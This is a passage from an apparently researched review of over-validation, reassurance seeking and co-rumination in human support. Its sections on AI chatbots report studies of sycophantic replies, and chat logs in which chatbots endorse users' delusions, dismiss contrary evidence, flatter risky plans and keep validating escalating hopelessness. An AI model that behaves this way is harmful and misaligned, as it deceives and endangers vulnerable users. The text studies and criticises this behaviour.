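Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain their effects, although the analysis was exploratory. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, which is consistent with people mistaking agreeableness for careful judgment. Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

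Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the model more, and in the first and third experiments were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. An AI developer who relies on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward replies that side with the user. A peer support service that judges its volunteers only by satisfaction scores could also reward the ones who over-validate.

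These participants were American adults with ordinary conflicts. The researchers did not select them for clinical distress or check whether they were depressed or anxious, so the results do not show how a person in crisis would react. The researchers measured judgments and intentions straight after the reply and did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised or lost the friendship. Stanford University (2026) quotes Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but the experiments did not test this.

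Being less willing to repair a conflict is not always a mistake. Outside judges had already decided that the writer was at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had heard the other side in the live chats, and some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral group because, they explain, people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. Part of the difference may therefore have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise.

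That observation matters to anyone who tries to validate a feeling without taking a position on the interpretation. If the helper says only "Of course you're furious", the man may think she agrees that his brother manipulated their mother. She can prevent this by adding that she has heard only his side and doesn't know what his mother wanted. The experiments didn't test a reply like that, so they can't show whether it would have left people as willing to apologise as criticism did.

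### Whether humans are a fair comparison

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect, and sees sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on users' preferences. But Meng doubts that highly rated online comments and expert responses reflect how people treat each other in real life, where people are also likely to be sycophantic, in a passage that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng adds that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic, and that balancing support with disagreement is an open problem, particularly for vulnerable people.

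Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that any single human baseline is imperfect. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their results also held when they used judgments from paid online workers. They do not know whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

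Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people in general. A friend who hears about the will may well take the man's side. But he knows she is his friend and can allow for her bias, whereas many participants took an AI model's agreement for an impartial opinion. The objection does not affect the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another and did not depend on how often humans agree.

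Cheng and colleagues point out that they varied warmth and agreement separately, which shows that a model can be warm without endorsing the user. This does not fully answer Meng's point about empathy, because participants still preferred the replies that agreed with them, and a friendly tone is not the same as acknowledging why someone is hurt.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

In March 2026, Moore, Anthis and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the first detailed study of what chatbots had written to people who developed delusions while using them. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. An AI model classified the messages under 28 headings, and the researchers checked a sample of 560.

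Chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in 59,822 messages. On average, these made up 29% of the chatbot messages in each person's logs. The count covers any claim that is impossible or wildly implausible, whether or not the user raised it first. It is approximate, since in a sample of 20 chatbot messages, human raters confirmed nine of the 12 that an AI model had marked as endorsing a delusion.

Moore and colleagues also found positive affirmation in 65% of chatbot messages. This higher figure is a poor measure of over-validation because it includes emotional validation and reassurance as well as praise for the user's ideas. A reply that said only "that sounds frightening" could count towards it, even though guidance on psychosis recommends such replies.

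Some of the logs show how agreement can stop people from checking their beliefs. One user came to believe that an AI was sentient and suffering, but showed the chatbot articles and comments from contacts that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it.

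Acknowledging the feeling did not always prevent the more serious error. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots validated the feelings behind them in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%. Moore and colleagues are inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged the violence, reporting about a third of cases in two places and 17% in another.

Moore and colleagues recruited people who said that chatbots had harmed them, many from a support group for such users, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs can show that chatbots sometimes endorse delusions at length and what those conversations look like, but not how common this is among all users, because people who came to no harm had no reason to take part. The study also had no comparison group and no diagnoses or records of participants' mental health. About 81% of the chats with a known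 model were with GPT-4o.

It is also unclear from the logs whether the chatbots strengthened the delusions or merely repeated them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence in the order of the messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when chatbots' messages could influence users than when only users' messages could influence chatbots.

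Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. The most persistent influence on a chatbot was its own earlier messages. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. An early "yes, they are watching you" may therefore be harder to undo than it looks, because the chatbot bases its next reply on text that includes it.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could make a user's beliefs more extreme just after the chatbot had agreed with them. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but it would be unethical because it would mean deliberately encouraging some people's delusions.

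Researchers can instead test chatbots on simulated users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), raters noted that GPT-4o reinforced delusions and claimed to be conscious. GPT-5 did better and often challenged false claims, but one rater observed that it often began a correction with a short statement that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot that opens with "You're right to be suspicious" has endorsed part of the belief before correcting it. It could acknowledge the fear without endorsing the belief by saying "It must be frightening to feel watched."

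### When agreement is right

Neutrality is not always safe, however. Suppose a woman has emails showing that a colleague presented her work as his own. If she asks whether she is overreacting and the helper answers that there are two sides to every story, the helper has invalidated a well-supported appraisal. The helper should say that the colleague took credit for her work and that this was wrong.

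People who have been wronged may need others to take their side. *Third-party Punishment Victim Empowerment* reports five preregistered experiments in which victims felt more empowered when a third party punished the offender, and even more so when the whole group did. The punishment confirmed that the offender had broken a shared rule and that the victim still belonged to the group. A helper who agrees that the colleague did wrong might give the woman some of the same support, although the experiments tested punishment rather than verbal agreement.

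The helper should agree only with what the evidence supports. The emails show what the colleague did, but not that he has always hated her or that she should resign. When the facts are uncertain, the helper can make the agreement conditional, much as Bill's therapist did with Bill's anger at his friend. For example, the helper could tell the man with the brother, "If he pressured her into signing, that was a serious wrong."

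The same care is necessary with people who have had delusions, because a new accusation may still be true. A patient who has wrongly accused the nurses before may later have her purse stolen. Staff should look for the purse as well as follow the guidance on delusions by saying that it must be upsetting.

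## When validation is repeated and nothing else is offered

A helper can over-validate someone by repeating the same kind of affirmation, even if the facts support it. Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her report writes to a helper every evening for two weeks. Each time she describes the meeting, and the helper answers that anyone would have felt humiliated. The answer is true, and the helper never agrees that the manager did it on purpose. But after two weeks the woman still hasn't asked what was wrong with the report, and she is just as afraid of losing her job.

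Each of these replies would seem fine on its own. The problem is that, over the conversation, the woman feels heard, discloses more and receives the same acknowledgment, without getting closer to a new view of her situation or a next step.

### Why talking may not ease a feeling

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, argue that talking about a bad experience doesn't by itself get rid of the emotion, though many people believe it does. Someone who describes an upsetting event has to recall it, usually interprets it the same way as before, and so feels the same emotion again. If the woman still thinks her manager set out to humiliate her, she may feel humiliated every time she tells the story.

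On this theory, a comforting listener relieves distress for a few hours and brings the two people closer, but doesn't change how the distressed person interprets what happened. When the relief wears off, the person wants to talk again. Nils and Rimé think that people mistake this relief for recovery. They also note that people who share a bad experience mostly want comfort, and that listeners offer more comfort and less discussion when the experience is more intense. Two well-meaning people could easily end up repeating the same conversation.

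Earlier research gives the theory some support. When people recalled emotional events they had told others about and events they had kept secret, the two kinds still affected them about equally. This comparison can't show how the shared events would have affected them if kept secret, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that talking alone resolves an emotion.

### Friends who dwell on problems together

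The closest everyday equivalent is co-rumination, which the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced as a research topic in 2002. Friends who co-ruminate discuss the same problems at length, speculate about them and concentrate on how bad they feel. In Rose's questionnaire study of 608 pupils in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys. *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008) reports that this difference helped to explain why girls were both more distressed and more satisfied with their friendships.

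Rose and two colleagues later followed pupils over time. Co-rumination predicted better friendships among both girls and boys, but it predicted rising symptoms only among girls.

Co-rumination may bring friends closer because they confide in each other, and may cause distress because they dwell on their problems. In Rose's 2002 data, as Calmes and Roberts describe them, co-rumination was linked to closeness through its overlap with self-disclosure, and to distress through its overlap with rumination, the habit of going over problems alone. Belgian researchers tried to separate the two effects by distinguishing friends who brood together from friends who reflect on a problem together, and found that brooding together predicted later depressive symptoms in girls.

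Reviews have since confirmed the link with depression, but it is small. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults and found a correlation of 0.128. At that size, differences in co-rumination account for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms. The link was no stronger in girls than in boys, and weaker in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults.

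Another meta-analysis found that co-rumination had a correlation of 0.15 with symptoms of depression and anxiety, which fell to 0.08 after the researchers controlled for how much people ruminated alone. Its correlation with relationship quality was 0.42. Co-rumination therefore seems to be much more strongly associated with closeness than with distress.

Most of these studies compare different people, so they can't show whether co-ruminating more makes a particular person worse. *More benefits than costs* (2025) tested this by questioning 510 Dutch adolescents four times. Those who generally co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms, as in earlier research. But when adolescents co-ruminated more than was usual for them, they reported better friendships and no more depressive symptoms than usual, and the change did not predict later symptoms. Unhappy young people may co-ruminate more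 because they have more problems to discuss.

Results for adults are mixed too. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* reports that, in a representative sample, adults who co-ruminated more were more anxious but no more depressed or stressed. They also reported less loneliness and greater well-being.

In their systematic review, *Co-rumination and depression*, Badawi and Ingram (2025) conclude that co-rumination may be a prominent risk factor for depression, partly because it can create new stress and because depression can spread between people, though they call for more studies to replicate the findings. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* also cites evidence that when someone co-ruminates, their best friend's symptoms can rise along with their own. This could matter for peer supporters,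 who may have been through something similar. The same study notes that the effects vary widely, with some adolescents gaining a better friendship and others becoming more depressed or anxious.

Experiments offer better evidence of cause. In one, researchers asked 172 pairs of friends to discuss the most stressful problem that one of them had outside the friendship. They told some pairs to co-ruminate and let the others talk as they normally would. Co-rumination made people feel more stressed and upset, among other negative emotional effects. So it can make people feel worse in the moment, even if the Dutch adolescents showed no lasting harm.

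None of this is a reason to avoid supporting a distressed friend. *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* measured support and co-rumination separately and controlled for the adolescents' earlier distress. Those who felt more supported by their best friend had fewer symptoms of anxiety, depression and stress, while those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms of all three.

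Co-rumination also differs from repeated validation. It requires two people who both dwell on the problem, and the questionnaires don't measure whether the listener said the feelings made sense. A helper who answers "that sounds humiliating" every evening is not necessarily ruminating, but may be giving the other person an opportunity to ruminate.

### Comfort compared with a new perspective

Two sets of experiments compared listeners who comforted people and listeners who offered another way to see what had happened. Both sets used disturbing films so that everyone reacted to the same event.

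In 2004, Stephen Lepore and colleagues published studies of 115 female students in the United States and 146 in Spain. The students watched a dramatisation of a real gang rape. Afterwards some did not talk about it, some talked alone, some talked to a listener who validated their reactions, and the rest talked to a listener who challenged them by suggesting a more hopeful perspective. They all watched the film again on another day.

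In both countries, students who had talked to the challenging listener benefited most emotionally, cognitively and physiologically. Talking alone or to the validating listener helped modestly at best. Nils and Rimé report that only the challenged students recovered better than those who had not talked at all.

Nils and Rimé tested conversations between people who already knew each other by having 89 psychology students each bring a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. Each guest watched nine and a half minutes of film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then discussed it with the student for five to ten minutes.

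The researchers had told half of the students to be empathic, understanding and sympathetic, and the other half to stay emotionally neutral. Within each half, some students also had to offer a positive perspective, such as that the footage had led to changes in the law or that people are capable of great kindness too. The others were to express no opinion. Two days later, 81 of the guests came back and watched the film again.

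| How the listener behaved | Upset by the film, straight after talking (1 to 10) | Upset by the film, two days later (1 to 10) | Felt close to the listener, straight after talking (1 to 7) | Thought the talk had helped, two days later (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and a new perspective | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| New perspective only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
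| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Guests who heard a new perspective were less upset both straight after the conversation and two days later, when they saw the film again. They also thought better of human nature both times. Comfort did not have this effect. Guests whose listener comforted them were slightly more upset straight afterwards than those whose listener stayed neutral, though this difference had gone two days later.

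Comfort instead made guests feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but only on the first day. Comforted guests also tended to rate the conversation as more helpful two days later, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. If the difference is real, people gave somewhat better ratings to conversations that had not made them less upset.

Guests who received both comfort and a new perspective were less upset than those who received only comfort. They also felt about as close to their listener, so a helper can offer both.

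The experiment is weaker evidence against validation than it may seem, because the students who offered a new perspective also had to validate the guest's emotions by insisting they were "completely normal and legitimate". Even students who otherwise stayed neutral were instructed to do this. The students who only gave comfort had to show sympathy and understanding without giving opinions, so they may have done less to explain why the guest's reaction made sense. The results are best read as evidence that acknowledgment with a new perspective works better than sympathy without one.

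Nils and Rimé conclude that simply putting an emotion into words made it worse. Their design can't show this, because they did not ask the guests how upset they were before the conversation and had no group that stayed silent. The comforted guests may have become more upset while talking, or the guests with a neutral listener may have calmed down more.

People can also reinterpret a film about strangers much more easily than their own loss. Telling a student that a disturbing film led to better laws gives her true and relevant information, but it would be cruel to tell a rape survivor that it's not that bad. Marigold's research on people with low self-esteem suggests that a cheerful interpretation can also leave people feeling dismissed.

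Nils and Rimé suggest that people need comfort soon after a bad event and become more open to a new perspective later. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and in their experiment a new perspective helped within minutes. People probably take longer to reconsider something that has changed their own lives.

### A treatment based on validation

One trial tested something closer to sustained validation. Linehan had combined acceptance and change in dialectical behaviour therapy because she thought clients needed both. In *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (2002), Linehan and colleagues compared the full therapy with a treatment that kept its main acceptance strategies but left out its methods for changing behaviour. The participants were 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder. Treatment lasted a year, and the researchers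 tested the women's urine for opiates three times a week.

| Result | Dialectical behaviour therapy | Validation and a 12-step programme |
|---|---|---|
| Women who stayed for the full year | 64% | 100% (all 12) |
| Opiate use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose significantly |
| Tests positive for opiates, four months after treatment | 27% | 33% |
| Overall psychological symptoms | Fell | Fell |

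The rise in opiate use fits the idea that validation becomes less useful when people get no help to act differently. The women may have needed skills for coping with cravings that the therapists in the validation group did not teach. However, both groups used opiates less than before treatment, and four months after treatment ended, the two groups had similar proportions of positive tests.

The validation group's perfect attendance is a strong argument against calling validation useless, because these women are hard to keep in treatment and can't benefit from the rest of it if they leave. Dimeff and Linehan (2008), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers*, report that in an earlier trial with similar women, dialectical behaviour therapy also kept 64%, compared with 27% in the usual treatment. They also recall that some of Linehan's early suicidal patients became enraged or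 hopeless when she stopped emphasising change, but nobody left the validation group for that reason.

But the women in that group received much more than validation. They had to attend at least one Narcotics Anonymous meeting a week at the clinic, run by their two therapists, who were also members. A 12-step programme involves a demand for change, because members are expected to stop using drugs and make amends for harm they have done. Both groups also took a medicine that replaced heroin. Any of these could have kept the women coming to treatment or reduced their drug use.

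Unlike a helper who gives the same answer every evening, the therapists did not affirm everything. Dimeff and Linehan write that the therapists validated behaviour only if it served the woman's long-term goals, which is Linehan's test of effectiveness. If a woman said that heroin was the only thing that helped, they would presumably have told her that her craving made sense, but not that using again did.

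With only 23 women, the trial was too small to show how much difference the change strategies made. Self-reports also call for caution, because women in the validation group reported their own opiate use less accurately than the others did. They may not have wanted to disappoint therapists who had been kind to them, but the trial did not test this.

### Validation spirals in simulated chats

A chatbot can repeat itself for longer than a friend would, because it doesn't get tired or bored. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026), in *TherapyProbe*, looked for conversations in which mental health chatbots go wrong gradually. In one kind of failure, which they call a validation spiral, the chatbot repeatedly validates negative thoughts and never offers another way to see them or a way to cope.

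The researchers tested three small open chatbots: MentaLLaMA-13B, ChatCounselor, and a version of Mistral-7B adapted for mental health. When a message mentioned suicide directly, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. In longer conversations, the researchers found 67 different paths to failure. The most common kind was the validation spiral (19), followed by failure to recognise a growing crisis (15) and replies that became mechanical (12).

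One of the spirals begins with a simulated user who feels down and says nothing matters any more. The chatbot says it is sorry and that this sounds like a difficult time. By the fifth turn the user keeps thinking that everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot calls this painful and "understandable". At the twelfth turn the user sees no point in continuing and thinks nothing will ever change. The chatbot replies that it hears how hopeless the user feels, and adds, "That exhaustion is valid."

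Chandra and colleagues say that each reply in such a conversation looks appropriate and that only the trajectory is harmful. This is true of the first reply but not the later ones. Someone who says that others would be better off without them may be thinking of suicide, and a careful helper would have asked about it at once. The chatbot's answer could even sound like agreement that the user is a burden. This example combines repetition with missed danger, while the woman's two weeks of messages more clearly show harm caused by the sequence.

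Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, simulated all the patients. MentaLLaMA-7B, a smaller relative of one of the chatbots being tested, classified which conversations had failed. When it reported a validation spiral in test conversations that people had labelled, it was right about 73% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the main study, about five of the 19 spirals it reported were false positives.

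The counts also don't show how often validation spirals happen, because the researchers used a search method that tried different things for the patient to say and was rewarded for reaching a failure. Validation spirals earned the second-highest reward, after missed crises. The search could also make the patient express more distress at any turn, so a patient who sounded more hopeless at the twelfth turn than at the first may have done so regardless of what the chatbot said. The study shows that these chatbots can keep validating someone whose messages become more distressed, but not that the validation made anyone worse.

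Practitioners' opinions give some support to the idea that the pattern is harmful. Two clinical psychologists and a counsellor read 12 of the transcripts without knowing how the researchers had classified them, and all three found the validation spirals concerning. One of the psychologists said that a person who vents without reframing is "essentially practicing hopelessness". Another practitioner compared the chatbots, which failed to notice indirect signs of crisis, to undertrained peer counsellors who focus on validation. However, these opinions are based on a few transcripts, and the experiments with films only partly support the claim about venting.

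Chandra and colleagues also report that the pattern recurred in five of six models. These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

### Whether there is a right ratio

To prevent these spirals, Chandra and colleagues advise developers to track the ratio of validation to intervention, and to require a reframing or a coping suggestion after "N consecutive validations". But they don't give a value for N or test whether any value helps.

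Research on humans doesn't identify the point at which another sympathetic reply becomes harmful either. Nils and Rimé compared conversations with and without a new perspective, but did not vary how much sympathy or new perspective the listener gave. Linehan's trial compared whole treatments, and Dimeff and Linehan describe a balance between acceptance and change but don't quantify it. Studies of co-rumination find that people who do more of it tend to have slightly more symptoms, but don't identify a threshold for harm.

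A fixed number would also work badly in practice. If a widower describes his wife's last week over five messages, a system that must reframe after three would interrupt him with advice before he had finished. Chandra and colleagues themselves list jumping to solutions too early as a separate failure. But if the woman with the critical manager sends two messages an evening and the count restarts with each conversation, the system will never reach three, however many weeks she keeps writing.

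A chatbot could also satisfy the rule without helping. "That sounds humiliating. Have you tried going for a walk?" validates the woman's feelings and suggests a way to cope, but she is no closer to knowing whether her job is safe. Requiring a reframing could invalidate someone whose interpretation is correct, such as a woman who rightly believes her partner is abusive.

It makes more sense to look at whether anything has changed since the first evening. A helper could check whether the woman has mentioned a new fact, considered another explanation, or at least felt calmer for longer after they talk. If none of this has happened, the helper could say, "You've told me about that meeting most evenings, and I can see it still hurts. Does it help to go over it, or would you rather work out what to ask your manager?"

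This reply acknowledges the hurt again, but it also mentions the repetition and offers a next step, while leaving her free to talk about the meeting. If she says she has already arranged to see her manager on Thursday and only wants company until then, another evening of sympathy may be exactly what she needs. If instead she asks every night whether she is going to be sacked, she wants certainty more than sympathy, and comfort can keep her fear going in a different way.

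## When reassurance keeps the fear going

The woman whose manager criticised her report might ask every night whether she is going to be sacked. A helper who answers "No, they won't sack you over one report" contradicts her interpretation, but the reply can still become a form of over-validation. Each time, the helper accepts that she needs an answer before she can sleep, and if she asks often enough, the answers can keep her afraid.

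### How relief rewards the question

Psychologists explain this as negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, reassurance lowers anxiety, and the relief makes the person more likely to seek reassurance again.

Suppose a man has health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness. His doctor has examined him and found nothing wrong with his heart. One evening, the cycle might go like this:

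1. His chest feels tight, and he wonders whether he is having a heart attack.
2. He asks his wife whether it could be his heart.
3. She reminds him that the doctor found nothing wrong, and his fear falls.
4. The relief rewards him for asking. He doesn't find out whether the fear would have passed without an answer.
5. An hour later, he remembers that his chest wasn't tight when the doctor examined him. The doubt returns, and asking is the quickest way he knows to end it.

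The next evening, a weaker twinge may be enough to make him ask for reassurance. A similar cycle occurs in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, unwanted thoughts and feel driven to do things that reduce the distress. Asking "Are you sure I locked the door?" can serve the same purpose as going back to check.

For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. Sixteen of the 20 did so every day. Both groups said the relief was brief, and one person described thinking of new questions on the way out of the consulting room. When they couldn't get reassurance, most kept asking or tried someone else.

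Relief is only part of the reason people keep asking for reassurance. All ten people with OCD usually felt better after reassurance, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Perhaps occasional relief is enough to keep someone asking. People may also want to pass on responsibility. One participant with OCD would pretend something was wrong with a tap so that someone else would be the last to look at it. Then any flood would not be the participant's fault.

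These interviews fit the theory but don't test whether doubt returns sooner after reassurance than without it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis also cite research in which people with OCD felt better when they received reassurance than when they didn't, although the benefit faded. A relative who gives reassurance therefore sees it work, which makes it hard to stop.

None of this makes a single reassuring answer harmful. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* quotes a definition of excessive reassurance seeking as repeatedly asking for safety information "despite having already received this information". The man was right to ask his doctor about his heart, and he should ask again if he develops a new symptom.

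### Asking whether anyone cares

People with depression may seek reassurance about their worth. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarises the psychologist James Coyne's proposal, from the 1970s, that this can damage the relationships they depend on. For example, a depressed woman might ask her partner whether he still loves her. He says yes, but she suspects he is only being kind, so she asks again. Eventually he becomes irritated and pulls away, which seems to confirm her fear.

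Thomas Joiner and other psychologists developed Coyne's account. Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007) describe two lines of research, one on how reassurance seeking affects the link between depression and low social support, and one on whether it makes people more vulnerable to depression under stress. One of the six studies in Joiner and Metalsky's *Excessive Reassurance Seeking* (2001) followed people who had no depressive symptoms at the start. Those who later developed symptoms had already been seeking more reassurance than those who stayed well. This makes it less likely that reassurance seeking is only a result of depression, but something else, such as an unstable relationship, could still cause both.

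*Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) combined 38 studies, with 6,973 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.32 between reassurance seeking and current depression. This is much stronger than the correlation for co-rumination, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in depression.

The evidence that reassurance seeking drives people away is weaker. Across 16 studies, the correlation between reassurance seeking and rejection was only 0.14. It was stronger when researchers asked the reassurance seekers about rejection than when they asked the other people involved. Some reassurance seekers may feel more rejected than they are, or others may be reluctant to admit rejecting them.

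### Less reassurance without less validation

A helper who sees this cycle may stop answering altogether, but ignoring a frightened person replaces over-validation with under-validation. According to Halldorsson and Salkovskis, therapists often tell patients to stop seeking reassurance and relatives to withhold it or ignore the requests. But their interviewees with OCD described feeling angry, frustrated or abandoned when this happened. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively.

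Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) is a treatment designed to avoid both. It aims to reduce accommodation, such as parents staying home with an anxious child or giving constant reassurance. The child never meets the therapist. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes how the therapist works with the parents over 12 weekly sessions:

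1. They discuss the child's problems and the reasons for the treatment.
2. The parents learn to give supportive responses, which acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child can cope with it.
3. They list the ways in which the family accommodates the fear, and choose one to change.
4. The parents make a detailed plan and explain it to the child in a letter.
5. They keep to the plan, with help in handling the child's reactions, and then choose another accommodation to reduce.

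If a girl asks ten times every night whether a burglar will break in, her parents might decide to answer only the first time. When she asks again, they could say, "I know you're really scared, and I know you can get through feeling scared." They still accept her fear but don't repeat the promise that nothing will happen.

Eli Lebowitz and colleagues compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which the children themselves saw a therapist for 12 sessions. Evaluators who didn't know which treatment each child had received found significant improvement in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*. Questionnaires from parents and children showed equivalent improvement in the two groups. The trial was designed to test whether SPACE was at least about as good as CBT, so the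 higher percentage doesn't prove that SPACE was better.

Open Minds' *Entirely Parent-Based Treatment As Effective As Individual CBT For Youth Anxiety Disorder* reports that accommodation fell in both groups, but further with SPACE. The trial is good evidence that parents can accommodate less while still acknowledging fear, and that their children do well. Parents learned to do both together, so the trial can't separate how much each helped. It also had no untreated group, so we don't know how many children would have improved without treatment.

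The same approach could work for adults. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping people to seek support instead of reassurance. They define support as encouragement, confidence or assistance in coping with distress, whereas reassurance is meant to make someone feel more certain that they are safe. The man with the tight chest could agree with his wife beforehand that she will stop answering repeated questions about his heart.

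| Reply | Example | What happens to the fear and the question |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | "It isn't your heart. The doctor said you're fine." | The fear falls for a while, and he learns to ask again |
| Refusal | "I'm not talking about this again." | He is left alone with the fear and may ask someone else |
| Support | "I can see you're frightened. We agreed I wouldn't answer that again, but I'll sit with you, and I think you can get through this." | She acknowledges the fear and leaves the question unanswered |

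He may not see the third reply as help, at least at first. Seven of the ten interviewees with health anxiety couldn't remember ever seeking support for it, and five of them couldn't tell support from reassurance. Interviewees with OCD who had sought support said they could use it to fight the disorder and that other people gave it happily.

### Whether sympathy makes pain worse

Chronic pain researchers have debated a similar problem for decades. According to the operant view, help and attention can reinforce pain behaviour, such as groaning or resting, and so contribute to disability. A husband who takes over the housework whenever his wife winces may be teaching her to do less. Researchers call such responses solicitous.

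Cano and Williams (2010) argue in *Social Interaction in Pain* that the operant view leaves out why people talk about pain. Someone who says "This pain is really getting me down" is telling a partner about a feeling, and a validating response can bring the couple closer and help both of them manage their emotions. Cano and Williams suggest that people may complain repeatedly because nobody has acknowledged their distress. If so, validation should reduce the complaints, whereas the operant view predicts that sympathy will increase them.

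Part of the disagreement comes from treating validation and solicitousness as the same thing. In one analysis that Cano and Williams describe, observed validation and invalidation fell into the same factor as punishing responses, such as irritation, while solicitous responses formed a separate factor with attempts to distract the patient. Partners can therefore acknowledge pain without taking over. A few patients in *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours* even found help invalidating, because they thought a partner who offered it must doubt their abilities or feel sorry for them.

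Several studies support the operant view. In an experiment by Chambers and colleagues, summarised in *The Social Modulation of Pain*, 120 healthy children put a hand in very cold water while their mothers talked to them. Girls reported the most pain when their mothers offered reassurance and empathy, and the least when their mothers distracted them. Boys' ratings did not differ between conditions. The mothers gave reassurance and empathy together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *When shared pain is not half the pain* (2021) found that chronic pain patients reported more pain and had a stronger brain response to it when a solicitous spouse was present.

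By contrast, experiments by the psychologist Steven Linton and colleagues suggest that validation can help. Vangronsveld and Linton (2012), in *The effect of validating and invalidating communication on satisfaction, pain and affect*, randomly assigned 28 nurses with recurring back pain to a validating or an invalidating interview. Nurses in the validating interview were more satisfied, and their pain and negative feelings fell. Frustration rose among those in the invalidating interview. The study had no neutral interview for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from harm done by invalidation.

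In *I see you're in pain* (2015), researchers briefly trained the partners or relatives of 20 people with chronic pain to validate them, without telling the people in pain. The partners and relatives then validated more and invalidated less, and the people in pain reported fewer negative feelings. The study had no untrained group, so the improvement might have happened anyway. *Effects of (in)validation and plain versus technical language* (2020) reports a larger experiment in which a computer-controlled character validated or invalidated 132 pain-free volunteers exposed to painful heat. They rated the pain about the same either way, though the researchers thought shortcomings in the simulation might explain this.

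These experiments measured reactions within a session. The best summary of longer-term effects is *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples* (Teichmüller, Galstyan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 11 studies. Most of the studies linked empathy or validation to better physical functioning or happier relationships, but the reviewers consider the evidence on pain inconclusive. In the study with the lowest risk of bias, men with chronic pain whose wives validated them more were in more pain and less satisfied with their marriages. The validation may have reinforced their pain, or their wives may have validated them more because they were already suffering more. Women with chronic pain showed no such pattern.

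Wilson, Martire and Sliwinski followed 145 people with knee arthritis for 18 months. Physical function improved more in patients whose spouses responded with more empathy when the patient expressed more pain, while solicitous responses made no clear difference. In another analysis of the same group, spouses who were confident in the patient's ability to manage the arthritis became more empathic over the first six months and less solicitous over the following year. Both changes were associated with better functioning in the patient. SPACE teaches parents a similar combination, but nobody assigned these spouses to behave that way, and patients who were recovering may simply have needed less help.

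On this evidence, a partner has little reason to stop acknowledging pain. There is a better case for offering less unrequested practical help, as Cano and Williams suggest doing when someone is expressing a feeling rather than asking for help.

### When the reassurance comes from a chatbot

A wife who has answered the same question six times will probably become impatient, and her husband may notice. A chatbot can answer at any hour and show no irritation, however often he asks. He avoids the rejection that Coyne described, but he also loses one of the few things that might have interrupted the cycle of seeking reassurance.

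Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-one described using AI as part of a compulsion, by seeking reassurance, confessing or asking it to make decisions. One person had stopped asking friends for reassurance and asked ChatGPT instead, and believed the friends took this as a sign of improvement. If a chatbot replaces friends or relatives as the source of reassurance, the people best placed to notice a problem may conclude that it has gone.

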